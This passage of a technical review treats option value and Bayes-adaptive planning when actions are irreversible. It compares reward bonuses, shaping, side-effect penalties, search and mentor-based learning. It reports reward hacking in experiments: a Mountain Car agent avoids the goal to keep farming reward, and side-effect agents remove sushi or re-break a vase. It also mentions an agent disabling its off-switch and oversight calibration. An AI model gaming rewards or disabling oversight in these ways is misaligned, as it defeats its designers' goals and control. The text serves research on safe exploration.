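| QMDP or Bayes-optimal | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QMDP or Bayes-optimal | 2.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The open-loop owner undervalues waiting by the quasi-option value, so a bonus of that size restores the right choice at every p. The bonus has to change with the owner's beliefs. A bonus fixed at 2.4, the quasi-option value at p = 0.6, is too large at p = 0.75, where the quasi-option value is only 1.5. The owner then values waiting at 2.25 + 2.4 = 4.65 and developing at 4.5, so the owner waits and gives up 0.75.

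One constant bonus, 30/17 (about 1.76), does work at every p. It equals the quasi-option value at p = 12/17, where the Bayes-optimal owner is indifferent. But a designer has to solve the problem to find that point, and the point moves if the payoffs or the chance of news change. If no news is coming, a bonus of 1.76 makes the open-loop owner wait at p = 0.6 and earn 0.6 instead of the 1.2 from developing at once.

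The right bonus also depends on how much of the value of waiting the planner already counts. An owner who thinks the choice is now or never gives waiting no value. By Traeger's decision rule, this owner needs a bonus equal to the quasi-option value plus the simple option value.

A bonus of 2.4 has no effect on Thompson sampling. If the owner draws "good conditions", developing now is worth 10 and developing a period later is worth 5, so the bonus would have to exceed 5 to change the choice. Quasi-option value never exceeds 5p, so it can't get that high. At p = 0.6 it is only 3.0, even if developing in bad conditions brings a loss of 600 per period. The owner therefore still develops whenever the draw is favourable, and loses 283 on average. The bonus needed to stop the owner depends on the gain from developing in good conditions, even though the harm comes from developing in bad ones.

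A bonus λ above 5 stops development at every p. This helps when p is below 12/17, because waiting is then the better choice. At p = 0.9, however, developing is worth 7.8 and waiting 4.5, so the bonus leaves the owner 3.3 worse off. No intermediate value of λ does better, because the owner's behaviour changes only when λ passes 5. An optimist who assumes conditions are good responds to the bonus in the same way.

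The problem gets worse if the owner collects the bonus in every period that the land stays undeveloped. At a discount factor of 0.95 with no final period, a bonus above 5 per period is worth more in total than the 100 that good land yields. An owner who has learned that conditions are good would still refuse to develop, so the option that the term preserved would be useless.

QMDP doesn't need a preservation bonus because it already values waiting as if the true state will be revealed. If no information will arrive, QMDP overvalues waiting even without the bonus, and adding one increases the error. At p = 0.8, it values developing at 5.6 and waiting at 4, so it correctly develops. With a bonus of 2.4, it waits and earns 2.8 instead of 5.6.

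The Bayes-optimal owner's value of waiting already includes the benefit that the bonus adds, so the bonus counts it twice. Between p = 0.71 and p = 0.85, a bonus of 2.4 makes this owner wait when developing would be better, losing up to 2.4 in value. Setting the bonus to the exact quasi-option value at the current belief doesn't prevent the mistake. At p = 0.75, that bonus raises the apparent value of waiting from 3.75 to 5.25, above the 4.5 from developing.

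### Terms that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified which reward terms can be added to an ordinary MDP without changing what a perfect planner does. The designer assigns each state a number φ, called a potential, based on how desirable the state is. On each move, the agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Moving to a better state brings a reward, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size.

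Lidayan and colleagues extend the idea to Bayes-adaptive problems by letting the potential depend on the whole history h, and so on what the agent has learned. The added reward is

$$F(h_{t+1})=\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t).$$

Over a whole run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at the same discount, so everything cancels except the first one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)\big)=-\phi(h_0).$$

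Every policy starts from the same history, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays as it was.

Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other kind of term is safe in every problem. For a term that departs from this form by Δ at some step, they construct a small environment, with no uncertainty, in which one action earns Δ/2 more real reward than another. The term gives the worse action an advantage of Δ, which reverses the choice. Another kind of term can still be harmless in a particular problem, as the bonus of 2.4 is for the Bayes-optimal landowner at p = 0.6, but a designer who doesn't know the problem in advance can't rely on this.

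The bonus λ fails the test because no later term subtracts it from the owner's return. A potential-based version assigns a potential of 2.4 to undeveloped land, 0 to developed land, and 0 once the problem ends. An owner who develops in the first period then loses 2.4 immediately. An owner who waits loses 2.4 later, either on developing in the second period or when the problem ends with the land undeveloped. At p = 0.75, developing at once is worth 4.5 − 2.4 = 2.1 and waiting is worth 3.75 − 2.4 = 1.35. The difference is still 0.75, so the Bayes-optimal owner still develops in the first period.

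### Who benefits from a potential

A potential can help a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead to see the payments cancel. Take the extreme case, a planner that considers only the next reward, and let the potential be the true Bayes-adaptive value V*. The planner chooses the action that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^*(s',h')\big]-V^*(s,h).$$

The last term is the same for every action, and the rest is what the Bayes-adaptive Bellman equation maximises. The planner is therefore Bayes-optimal, though it looks only one step ahead.

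In the land example at p = 0.6, the potential starts at 3.0. Without shaping, a one-step owner develops, because developing pays 0.6 on average in the first period and waiting pays 0. After the news, the average potential is 3.0 for undeveloped land and 0.6 for developed land. With shaping, developing scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 3.0 = −1.8, which is exactly the owner's loss from developing too soon. Waiting scores 0 + 3.0 − 3.0 = 0, so the owner waits.

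A designer who had V* wouldn't need a shortcut, but a rough potential may be enough. At p = 0.6, the potential only has to rate undeveloped land more than 0.6 above developed land to make the one-step owner wait, and the true difference is 2.4.

The further ahead a planner looks, the less a potential can change what it does, for better or worse. Lidayan and colleagues show that a planner following a shaped reward with a horizon of k steps loses at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$ over those steps compared with the best k-step plan, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest magnitude of the potential. At a discount factor of 0.95, this limit is $1.9\phi_{\max}$ for one step, $0.15\phi_{\max}$ for 50 steps and about $0.01\phi_{\max}$ for 100.

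Adding potentials doesn't help Thompson sampling. It plans exactly within the environment it has drawn, and the potentials cancel there just as they do in the true problem. With V* as the potential and good conditions drawn, developing at once is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and waiting is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so developing still leads by 5. Potentials that depend on beliefs don't help either, because they cancel along any sequence of beliefs that the planner simulates.

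The same argument covers optimism, QMDP and open-loop planning, provided that the planner looks all the way to the end. These methods go wrong because they plan for the wrong environment or mishandle future information, and adding a potential corrects neither error. Quasi-option value repaired the open-loop owner's decision because that bonus did not cancel, but it misled the Bayes-optimal owner for the same reason. So no single term can be safe for every planner and also repair a far-sighted planner that uses the wrong model.

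### What the potential should measure

Lidayan and colleagues use their split of V* into information and opportunity to explain why pseudo-rewards, which a designer adds to the real rewards, succeed or fail. A bonus for visiting new places stands in for the value of information. A penalty for bending a robot's joints too far stands in for low opportunity, because it signals a bad physical state before the robot has experienced one. Each works only as well as it tracks the real value. For example, a bonus for observations that are hard to predict can leave an agent watching a television that changes channels at random, because the pictures stay unpredictable even though they provide no useful information.

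Applied to the land at p = 0.6, the split shows where the value of keeping an option open lies. Opportunity is what the plot would be worth in the second period to an owner who had learned nothing, which is 0.6 whether or not the land has been developed. The rest is the value of information:

| Before the second period | Opportunity | Information, good news | Information, bad news | Information, average |
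|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped | 0.6 | 4.4 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Developed | 0.6 | 4.4 | −6.6 | 0 |

The plots differ only in the information column, although the cause was a physical act, building on the land. The average of 2.4 for undeveloped land is the quasi-option value. A preservation term that measured only opportunity would give the two plots equal value.

Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. By Lidayan and colleagues' analysis, it encourages the agent to try a range of actions but discourages it from entering states where its actions would stop having predictable effects. They cite experiments in which empowerment led agents to barricade themselves against flowing lava, even when this meant staying in a small corner. Empowerment is therefore a kind of preservation term, though it gives control over useless things as much weight as control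 over useful ones.

### The bandit and the mountain car

Lidayan and colleagues tested potentials on agents that were still learning. In one experiment, a training program had to find a good strategy for a bandit with two arms, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agent had ten pulls and did not know which arm was which. Without a potential, the program at first produced agents that explored too much, and corrected this only gradually.

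To speed this up, they counted how many times the agent had pulled the first arm that paid out. When they used this count as a potential, the program found low-regret strategies sooner and still converged to the best one. When they gave the agent the count directly as a reward, the program settled on agents that stuck with the first winning arm whatever happened next. An agent that pulled arms at random would get its first win from the bad arm about one time in ten, and the direct reward then made it worthwhile to keep pulling that arm.

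The second experiment used Mountain Car, a standard simulated task. A car starts in a valley and is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses 1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three terms based on how far the car was from the bottom of the valley:

- A direct reward for distance made the car swing higher early in training, but it then learned to avoid the goal so that it could go on collecting the reward.
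- With the current distance as a potential, the best policy stayed the same but the car learned no faster, possibly because it had to pay the reward back each time it rolled downhill.
- With the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, smoothed over time, the car explored more quickly and reached the goal sooner.

The last of these potentials depends on the history and not just on where the car is now. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential that never falls and has an upper limit, as this one does, eventually stops distorting an ordinary learner's policy, because its increases must shrink toward zero. A measure of remaining options falls whenever the agent closes one off, so the proof doesn't cover it. A designer would have to base such a measure on the physical state alone, where the 1999 result applies, or do without this guarantee.

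Both experiments support the theory for its intended purpose of guiding learners whose estimates are still poor, but neither contains an option that the agent can permanently lose. The bandit's arms stay available for all ten pulls, and the car can always roll back into the valley.

### Checking the sampled action

If a bonus can't repair Thompson sampling, a designer could use Thompson sampling to propose actions and check each proposal before the agent acts. The check would use the whole posterior instead of the sampled environment. In the land example, an owner who draws "good conditions" proposes to develop, and the check compares developing with waiting. An open-loop check assumes the owner will learn nothing more, while a closed-loop check accounts for what the owner will learn. If the proposal fails the check, the owner waits.

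| Average return | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, no check | −0.72 | 1.92 | 4.31 | 7.47 |
| With an open-loop check | 1.0 | 1.92 | 4.31 | 7.47 |
| With a closed-loop check | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.31 | 7.47 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.8 |

The check responds to the size of a possible loss, which a bonus does not. If bad conditions cost 600 per period, either check stops development at p = 0.6, and the owner earns 3.0 instead of losing 283. Checking also stops the risk from building up over many draws. The owner with p = 0.01 and no news loses 20 on average under plain Thompson sampling, but loses nothing with a check, because it rejects every proposal to develop.

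At p = 0.6 in the original example, however, the open-loop check still allows development, as would the minimum on average reward that Russo and colleagues suggest. Only the closed-loop check blocks it, and that check requires the value of waiting with learning included, which was too hard to compute in the first place. A designer could use QMDP's estimate instead, but if no news were coming and there were no final period, the check would block development at p = 0.6 forever.

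An open-loop check blocks the reversible trial at p = 0.5, as that minimum does. Applying the check only to irreversible steps avoids this. In the ten-period example where only development reveals the conditions, the owner then still earns 19.5, as with Thompson sampling, when undoing is free, and earns 0 instead of −4.5 when undoing is impossible.

A check that only accepts or rejects Thompson sampling's proposals cannot add an action that is never proposed. When the owner must pay 0.1 to keep the plot, Thompson sampling proposes either developing the land or giving it up. A closed-loop check would reject both because paying the fee is worth more, at 2.9, but drawing again would only produce the same two proposals. The check would have to do the planning and choose the action itself.

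### Keeping a way home

To apply the check only to irreversible steps, the agent must know which steps those are, and it may be uncertain about that too. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows why two simple tests fail.

An agent may be unable to guarantee its return even if a way back exists in every environment it might be in. In one of their examples, the agent can step to a place from which the return route differs between two equally likely environments. A test that checks one sampled environment at a time would always find a way back. But the agent doesn't know which route to take, so no single plan returns it in both environments.

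Testing for reversibility in the average environment fails as well. Suppose an action always takes the agent home in one of two equally likely environments and never does in the other. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so ten attempts bring the agent home 99.9% of the time. The real chance is 50%, however many times the agent tries.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead require one return plan for the whole posterior. If the agent is recalled at a random moment, the plan must bring it back to its starting point with at least a chosen probability δ, averaged over the posterior. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They therefore use a stricter condition that an ordinary planner can check, and allow any exploration that satisfies it.

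They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

With no constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Applying the constraint to the average model at the 0.98 level worked no better than having no constraint. The results come from one stretch of terrain, and exploring was the rover's only task, but they clearly show that preserving a way back can increase what an agent learns, because a trapped rover stops learning. Planning took longer, at about 5.9 seconds per step at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 for the unconstrained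 rover.

The constraint uses what the agent currently believes, but not what it expects to learn. The return plan is a fixed rule that ignores anything the agent might discover on its way back. In one small test map, the agent at first refused a move because it could see no way home, then made it after observing more of the map. A Bayes-adaptive planner would have taken the chance of such observations into account when it first considered the move.

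A return constraint also doesn't weigh the option against the gain from using it. Applied strictly, it forbids the landowner from developing in either period, even after good news. At p = 0.6, the owner would then earn 0, compared with 3.0 for the Bayes-optimal owner and 1.2 for developing at once. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its agent starts from a set of actions known to be safe and extends the set by assuming that similar states carry similar risks.

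### Charging for lost options

A penalty is more flexible than a constraint, since a large enough gain can outweigh it. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several penalties for side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases. They were mainly concerned with rewards that omit something important, and only indirectly with agents that will learn more later. But a robot that keeps its options open in case its instructions are corrected does so for much the same reason that an owner leaves land undeveloped in case new information arrives.

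Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the states that an action puts out of reach. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, with 1 for immediately and 0 for never. If the agent is now in s, and would have been in s′ had it done nothing, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

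$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

They compared relative reachability with a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can get back to s′. In their test, an agent must push a box out of its way. The shortest path jams the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. On both paths the agent ends up on the far side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position, so the simpler penalty is the same for both. With that penalty, the agent took the shortest path and scored 0 on a scale where the desired behaviour scores 1. With relative reachability it scored close to 1, because a box in a corner rules out many more future positions than a movable one does.

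The choice of comparison state s′ matters as much as the measure. With relative reachability, an agent that compared its situation with the starting state took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would put every state with the sushi intact out of reach. An agent that compared its situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and in some versions put the vase back on the belt to break. An agent that compared each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

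Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with attainable rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ and penalises any action a that changes how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing (∅):

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

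Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the agent could collect under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent subtracts λ times the scaled penalty from its ordinary reward. The penalty counts increases in these values as well as decreases, partly because an agent that disabled its own off-switch would become more able to pursue almost any goal.

The method gave the best outcome in all five small grid environments, while relative reachability did so in three and an ordinary learner in two. Turner and colleagues attribute the lead over relative reachability to which comparison state the method uses and to its counting increases, and they expect that relative reachability would pass all five with the same choices. The auxiliary rewards were random, and in the box-pushing environment as few as five were enough.

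Choosing λ is as delicate here as it was for the landowner. Finishing the task in these environments earns a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode, and losing all the auxiliary rewards incurs a penalty of λ. The agent therefore never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That procedure would stop just below 5 for a landowner who uses Thompson sampling and receives a bonus λ for waiting, and at that value the owner develops as often as with no bonus.

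Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason why lost options matter, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else. When the current task ends in state s, the agent receives

$$\beta\sum_i P(i)\,V_i^*(s),$$

where P(i) is the probability of future task i, $V_i^*(s)$ is the best the agent could do on that task starting from s, and β is a weight. In their experiments, each task was to reach a particular state, and all states were equally likely.

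One test used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects two coins and can push two boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. An agent with no extra reward got both boxes stuck, and so did one rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the second agent lost that reward anyway and gained nothing by keeping the boxes retrievable. The future-task agent got no boxes stuck when it computed the reward exactly, and an average of 0.53 when a small neural network estimated it. The future-task agent also interfered with the sushi until Krakovna and colleagues stopped counting future tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

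### What the penalties assume about learning

These measures respond very differently when the landowner's beliefs change. The land has two physical states, developed and undeveloped, and developing it makes the undeveloped state unreachable. With no discounting of reachability, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 1/2, whether p is 0.6 or 0.99 and whether or not any news is coming.

Attainable utility preservation can be applied here with two auxiliary rewards, the payoff under good conditions and the payoff under bad ones. Developing raises what the owner can attain under good conditions from 5 to 10 and lowers it under bad ones from 0 to −12. The penalty before scaling adds the sizes of these two changes, so it is 5 + 12 = 17 at every p, and 5 of that comes from the owner making more money. Quasi-option value, by comparison, falls from 2.4 at p = 0.6 to 0.6 at p = 0.9.

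The future-task reward comes much closer. If good and bad conditions are treated as two possible tasks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 1, undeveloped land earns a future-task reward of 0.6 × 5 = 3.0, and developed land earns 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6. An owner who otherwise counts only the first period would value waiting at 3.0 and developing at 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which are the Bayes-optimal values.

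This works because the formula takes the best value for each task separately and then averages, as QMDP does with environments. It assumes that the agent will know its next task before it has to act on it. That is often reasonable for an agent that awaits new instructions, but 3.0 is too high for a landowner who will never learn the conditions. The result also depends on having the right probabilities and weight. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could without preventing the agent from finishing its current task, a criterion unrelated to how likely the agent is to learn something.

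| Method | What it measures | Does it depend on expected learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Return constraint | Chance of getting back to the start, given current beliefs | No, though the agent updates its beliefs as it goes |
| Relative reachability | States put out of reach | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Change in the ability to pursue other rewards | No |
| Future-task reward | Average value of unknown later tasks | It assumes that the agent will learn the task |

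None of the four preservation terms estimates whether useful information will arrive in time, which determines whether an open option is worth anything to the landowner. The terms may still prevent a great deal of harm if the designer has chosen the reward badly, which even a Bayes-optimal planner can't fix by planning better.

More recent work has turned to choosing λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on attainable utility preservation but replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models. They raise λ after each harmful outcome and lower it after each harmless one:

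$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. They prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α if a high enough λ makes the agent's behaviour safe. In two sets of experiments, the observed rates came close to the target. This removes the need to guess λ for an agent that makes many similar decisions. But λ goes up only after a loss, so an owner with a single plot would get the correction only after developing it.

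## What can be done instead of adding a term?

A preservation term is meant to offset an approximation's mistake, but it leaves the mistake in place. With enough computing power, a designer can instead have the agent plan more deeply, so that it makes the mistake less often. If an expert is available, the designer can have the agent ask for advice before it does something it can't undo.

### Many samples in one tree

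Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012, draws environments from the posterior, as Thompson sampling does. But it draws thousands of them before each action and pools the results in a tree of possible histories. It repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Draw one environment from the posterior.
2. Start from the agent's present history and move down the tree. At each history, choose the action with the highest score and let the drawn environment produce the result.
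3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it, then continue with a simple default policy.
4. Use the rewards to update the average return of every action taken in the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree. The score in step 2 is

$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where Q(h, a) is the average return so far from taking action a after history h, N(h) counts the simulations that have passed through h, and N(h, a) counts those that chose a there. The second part makes the planner go back to actions it has rarely tried. This is a form of optimism, but it can't do irreversible damage because the planner tries these actions only in simulation.

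In the two-period land example at p = 0.6, about 600 of every 1,000 simulations draw good conditions. Developing at once averages 1.2. If the simulated owner waits, the news separates the simulations into two histories, one with good conditions and one with bad. The planner learns to develop only in the first, so the average for waiting approaches 3.0.

If no news is coming, every simulation that waits reaches the same history. The planner must choose one action there for both kinds of environment, and the better choice is to develop, which averages 0.6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6, and the owner develops at once. BAMCP gets both of these cases right, while the open-loop owner and QMDP each get only one right.

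It does so because each simulated choice depends on the history, not on which environment the planner has drawn. In the shared tree, an action's average includes its results in every environment that could have led to that history, and later choices can differ only where the observations differ. BAMCP can therefore also find actions that aren't best in any single environment, such as paying 0.1 to keep the plot.

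The environments also reach each history in the right proportions, because a history is reached in more simulations under environments that make it likely. The mix of environments there matches the posterior the agent would hold after that history, so the planner doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree.

Earlier tree searches updated beliefs repeatedly during planning. Sparse sampling considers only a few randomly drawn results of each action and works backwards from the ends of the tree with the Bellman equation. In 2005, Wang and colleagues adapted it to trees of beliefs, using Thompson sampling to decide which actions to explore further. According to Guez and colleagues, such methods need on the order of TK posterior samples and many belief updates for K simulations of T steps, while BAMCP needs K samples and one update. For 60,000 simulations of 100 steps, that is roughly six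 million samples compared with 60,000.

In the 2012 tests, the planners had between a quarter of a second and 1.5 seconds per step. The choice of planner mattered much more on a larger maze than on a small problem. On the small problem, BAMCP scored 387.6, a later sparse-sampling method called BFS3 scored 382.2, and Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus scored 386. On the maze, BAMCP scored 965, BFS3 scored 241, and the exploration bonus scored 185.

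### What a search can miss

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's estimate converges to the Bayes-optimal value, to within a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows without limit, but they give no guarantee for a finite number. In their 2014 bandit experiments, where BAMCP did better than Thompson sampling, it ran 60,000 simulations before every step, or 7.2 million for a run of 120 steps. Thompson sampling needs one sample per step.

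A search that stops early can repeat the open-loop owner's mistake. If the default policy chooses at random in the second period, waiting looks worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, because the simulated owner often ignores the news. The estimate for developing is already right on average, at 1.2, because developing leaves no later choice to make. A poor default policy therefore lowers the estimated value of keeping an option open more than that of closing it, until the planner has run enough simulations to find the good continuation.

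Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose an irreversible step gains 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 10,000 with probability 0.001, so that it loses about 9 on average. If 1,000 simulations try the step, the chance that none of them contains the disaster is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

In that case the step appears to gain 1 every time, and an agent whose alternative is worth 0 takes it. Thompson sampling would take it 99.9% of the time, so the search does much better. But an open-loop planner that averaged exactly over the posterior would never take it.

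About 4,600 simulations of the step would reduce the chance of missing the disaster to 1%. A planner with a budget of 60,000 simulations may still run too few of the step, because it divides them among many actions and histories. If only one in sixty reaches the step, 1,000 simulations try it and the chance of missing the disaster is 37% again. The risk also builds up if the agent waits and runs a new search each turn. After five such searches, the chance that at least one has missed the disaster is about 90%.

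A designer can sample dangerous environments more often than their probability warrants and give each a smaller weight in the average. This keeps the average correct and makes the sample less likely to leave out a dangerous environment, but the designer has to know which ones are dangerous.

### Searching with learned models

BAMCP needs a prior that it can sample from, but designers often have only data. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) trains several neural networks on the same records of past behaviour and treats each as a candidate environment. The belief is a probability for each network, and it shifts towards the networks that best predict each new observation.

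The tasks have continuous states and actions, so the planner can't list every branch. Instead, it gradually adds new actions and outcomes to a history as more simulations pass through it. The environments are then no longer guaranteed to stay in the right proportions, so the planner updates its belief at every simulated step. Another network learns to imitate the results of the search, so the finished agent can act without searching.

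Chen and colleagues also bound the planner's error. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of simulations grows. The other, which comes from rough value estimates at the edge of the tree, shrinks as the search gets deeper. The constants depend on the problem, so a designer can't tell directly from the bound how many simulations are enough.

On twelve simulated movement tasks, the method averaged 80.25, against 76.50 for the best rival in Chen and colleagues' main comparison. But it still needed a penalty for actions whose value the networks disagreed on, and average performance fell without it. All the networks learn from the same data, so they may all be inaccurate in some situations. If the data contain no example of a particular kind of disaster, the networks may all fail to predict it, and then further simulation can't reveal it.

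A search also needs a state that records what the agent has already done. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Hau and Abate, studies tasks such as visiting three places in order on a slippery grid. Their version of BAMCP tracks the agent's progress. A simulation that makes the task impossible to complete, for example by entering a forbidden area, ends there with a value of zero. After the same amount of training on the three-place task, this version succeeded 99.81% of the time and ordinary BAMCP 7.84%. It also needed potential-based rewards for partial progress, since without them it succeeded only 5.67% of the time after that much training.

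Hau and Abate then added a check before each real action. If the model gives too high a probability of breaking a rule on the next step, the agent takes the search's second choice instead. By the end of training, this had reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The check as they describe it looks only one step ahead and doesn't test whether the second choice is safer.

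### Training on many environments

Meta-reinforcement learning does most of the computation before the agent acts. A designer trains a neural network on many environments, with the history as input, to maximize its total return, including the reward it receives while still learning about each environment. The best policy for this objective is the Bayes-optimal one, with the distribution of training environments as the prior.

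*VariBAD* (2019) keeps the belief separate from the policy. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains, one network turns the history into a probability distribution over hidden features of the task. Another predicts transitions and rewards from these features, which trains the first network to infer features that help with prediction. The policy receives the whole distribution, so it can respond to uncertainty. After training, the networks stay fixed and only the belief changes. In a small grid with a hidden goal, the agent closely matched Bayes-optimal behaviour, and from its third attempt it did as well as an agent given the goal's location.

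The method assumes that the designer has a suitable distribution of training tasks. Suppose every training plot in the land example could be returned to its undeveloped state for free. At p = 0.6, the best policy in training is to develop at once, which is worth 3.6, compared with 3.0 for waiting. An agent that learned this policy would earn only 1.2 on a plot where development was permanent, because it would have planned correctly but for the wrong prior.

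If development were permanent on a fraction f of the training plots, and the agent couldn't tell which, developing would be worth 3.6 − 2.4f, and the best policy would be to wait whenever f was above a quarter. If the agent could recognise permanent plots, it could learn a separate rule for them, but only by training on some. The agent can learn a similar bad habit from frequent restarts. When the training return covers several attempts at the same environment, a reckless first attempt can raise the total return because what it reveals improves later attempts.

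Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, observe that existing agents that adapt from their history without retraining have no way to use a separate measure of harm. They give each episode a harm budget and train the agent with a penalty on episodes that exceed it, raising the penalty as long as the worst episode is over budget. Their agent collected more reward and did less harm as its history grew, and it behaved more cautiously when given a smaller budget.

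The budget applies from the first episode, when the agent knows least. But it limits only expected harm, so a budget of 0.6 would still allow a 0.1% chance of losing 600. The designer also has to produce harmful outcomes in training for the agent to learn from, which is easier in simulation than in the real world.

### Language models that learn to backtrack

In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply Bayes-adaptive training to language models that solve mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards correct answers to the training problems, so a model that memorised the answers would be optimal. It would earn no extra reward by trying an approach and backtracking when it fails.

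BARL has the model write five solutions to each training problem. It treats each of their answers, along with the correct one, as a hypothesis about which answer earns the reward. It then scores each reasoning step by its average value across the hypotheses. It weights each hypothesis by the probability the model assigns to that answer, and reduces the weight when the rewards so far don't match what the hypothesis predicts.

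In a toy test, a model had to repeat a given symbol three times in a row within 29 steps. Training used the symbols 0 and 1, and the test used 2. The model trained the ordinary way memorised the answers for 0 and 1 and failed on 2. The BARL model learned to try a new triplet whenever the last one had failed, and did well on 2.

On four sets of mathematics problems, BARL raised average accuracy only slightly over GRPO, a common training method: from 58.4% to 60.3% for one model, from 63.5% to 65.1% for another, and from 58.9% to 59.3% for a third. It had a larger effect on length, with the first model using up to 50% fewer tokens than under GRPO. More backtracking didn't mean higher accuracy, since the untrained model backtracked more often and was less accurate.

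Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can have an exponentially higher return than a fixed one, which can't react to feedback. In their example, four answers are equally likely. A fixed policy succeeds a quarter of the time, while an adaptive one rules out wrong answers until it finds the right one. This advantage depends on being able to try again, since both policies would succeed a quarter of the time if the first answer were final.

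A language model can always abandon a line of reasoning by generating a few more tokens, so these experiments show that training can teach a model to use feedback, but not that it would avoid a step it couldn't undo. Zhang and colleagues plan to extend the method to coding and to agents that carry out tasks, where some steps, such as deleting a file, can be permanent.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

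All these methods rely on a prior or a set of training tasks, which may leave out the danger. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, drops the prior and gives the agent a mentor. The environment never restarts, some mistakes are permanent, and there may be infinitely many states. At each step, the agent can ask the mentor to demonstrate what to do in the current state. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor when each acts alone from the same starting state. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore has regret at every later step.

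The agent can't ask in every state, so it must transfer what it learns between similar ones. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. The assumption, called local generalization, is that

$$\big|\mu(s,m(s))-\mu(s,m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

If two states are close together, the mentor's action in one is nearly as safe in the other as the action the mentor would take there. The constant L limits how quickly the difference in safety can grow with the distance between the states.

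A learning algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers. The agent checks whether the mentor has taken that action in a state within distance ε of the current one. If so, the agent takes it; otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the response. It also asks at random times to keep improving its predictions.

This rule limits both the number and the size of mistakes. The learning algorithm wrongly predicts the mentor's action at most R times. When the agent acts on a wrong prediction, the mentor has already taken the same action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, so each mistake adds at most Lε of risk, and all of them together add at most LεR. One catastrophe can take away all the agent's remaining reward, so this total has to go to zero as the length of the run, T, grows, which a suitable choice of ε ensures.

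The theorem says that regret and the number of questions both grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero. The theorem also requires that the mentor's rule belong to a known and sufficiently simple class. Earlier guarantees for agents with a mentor covered only finitely many states.

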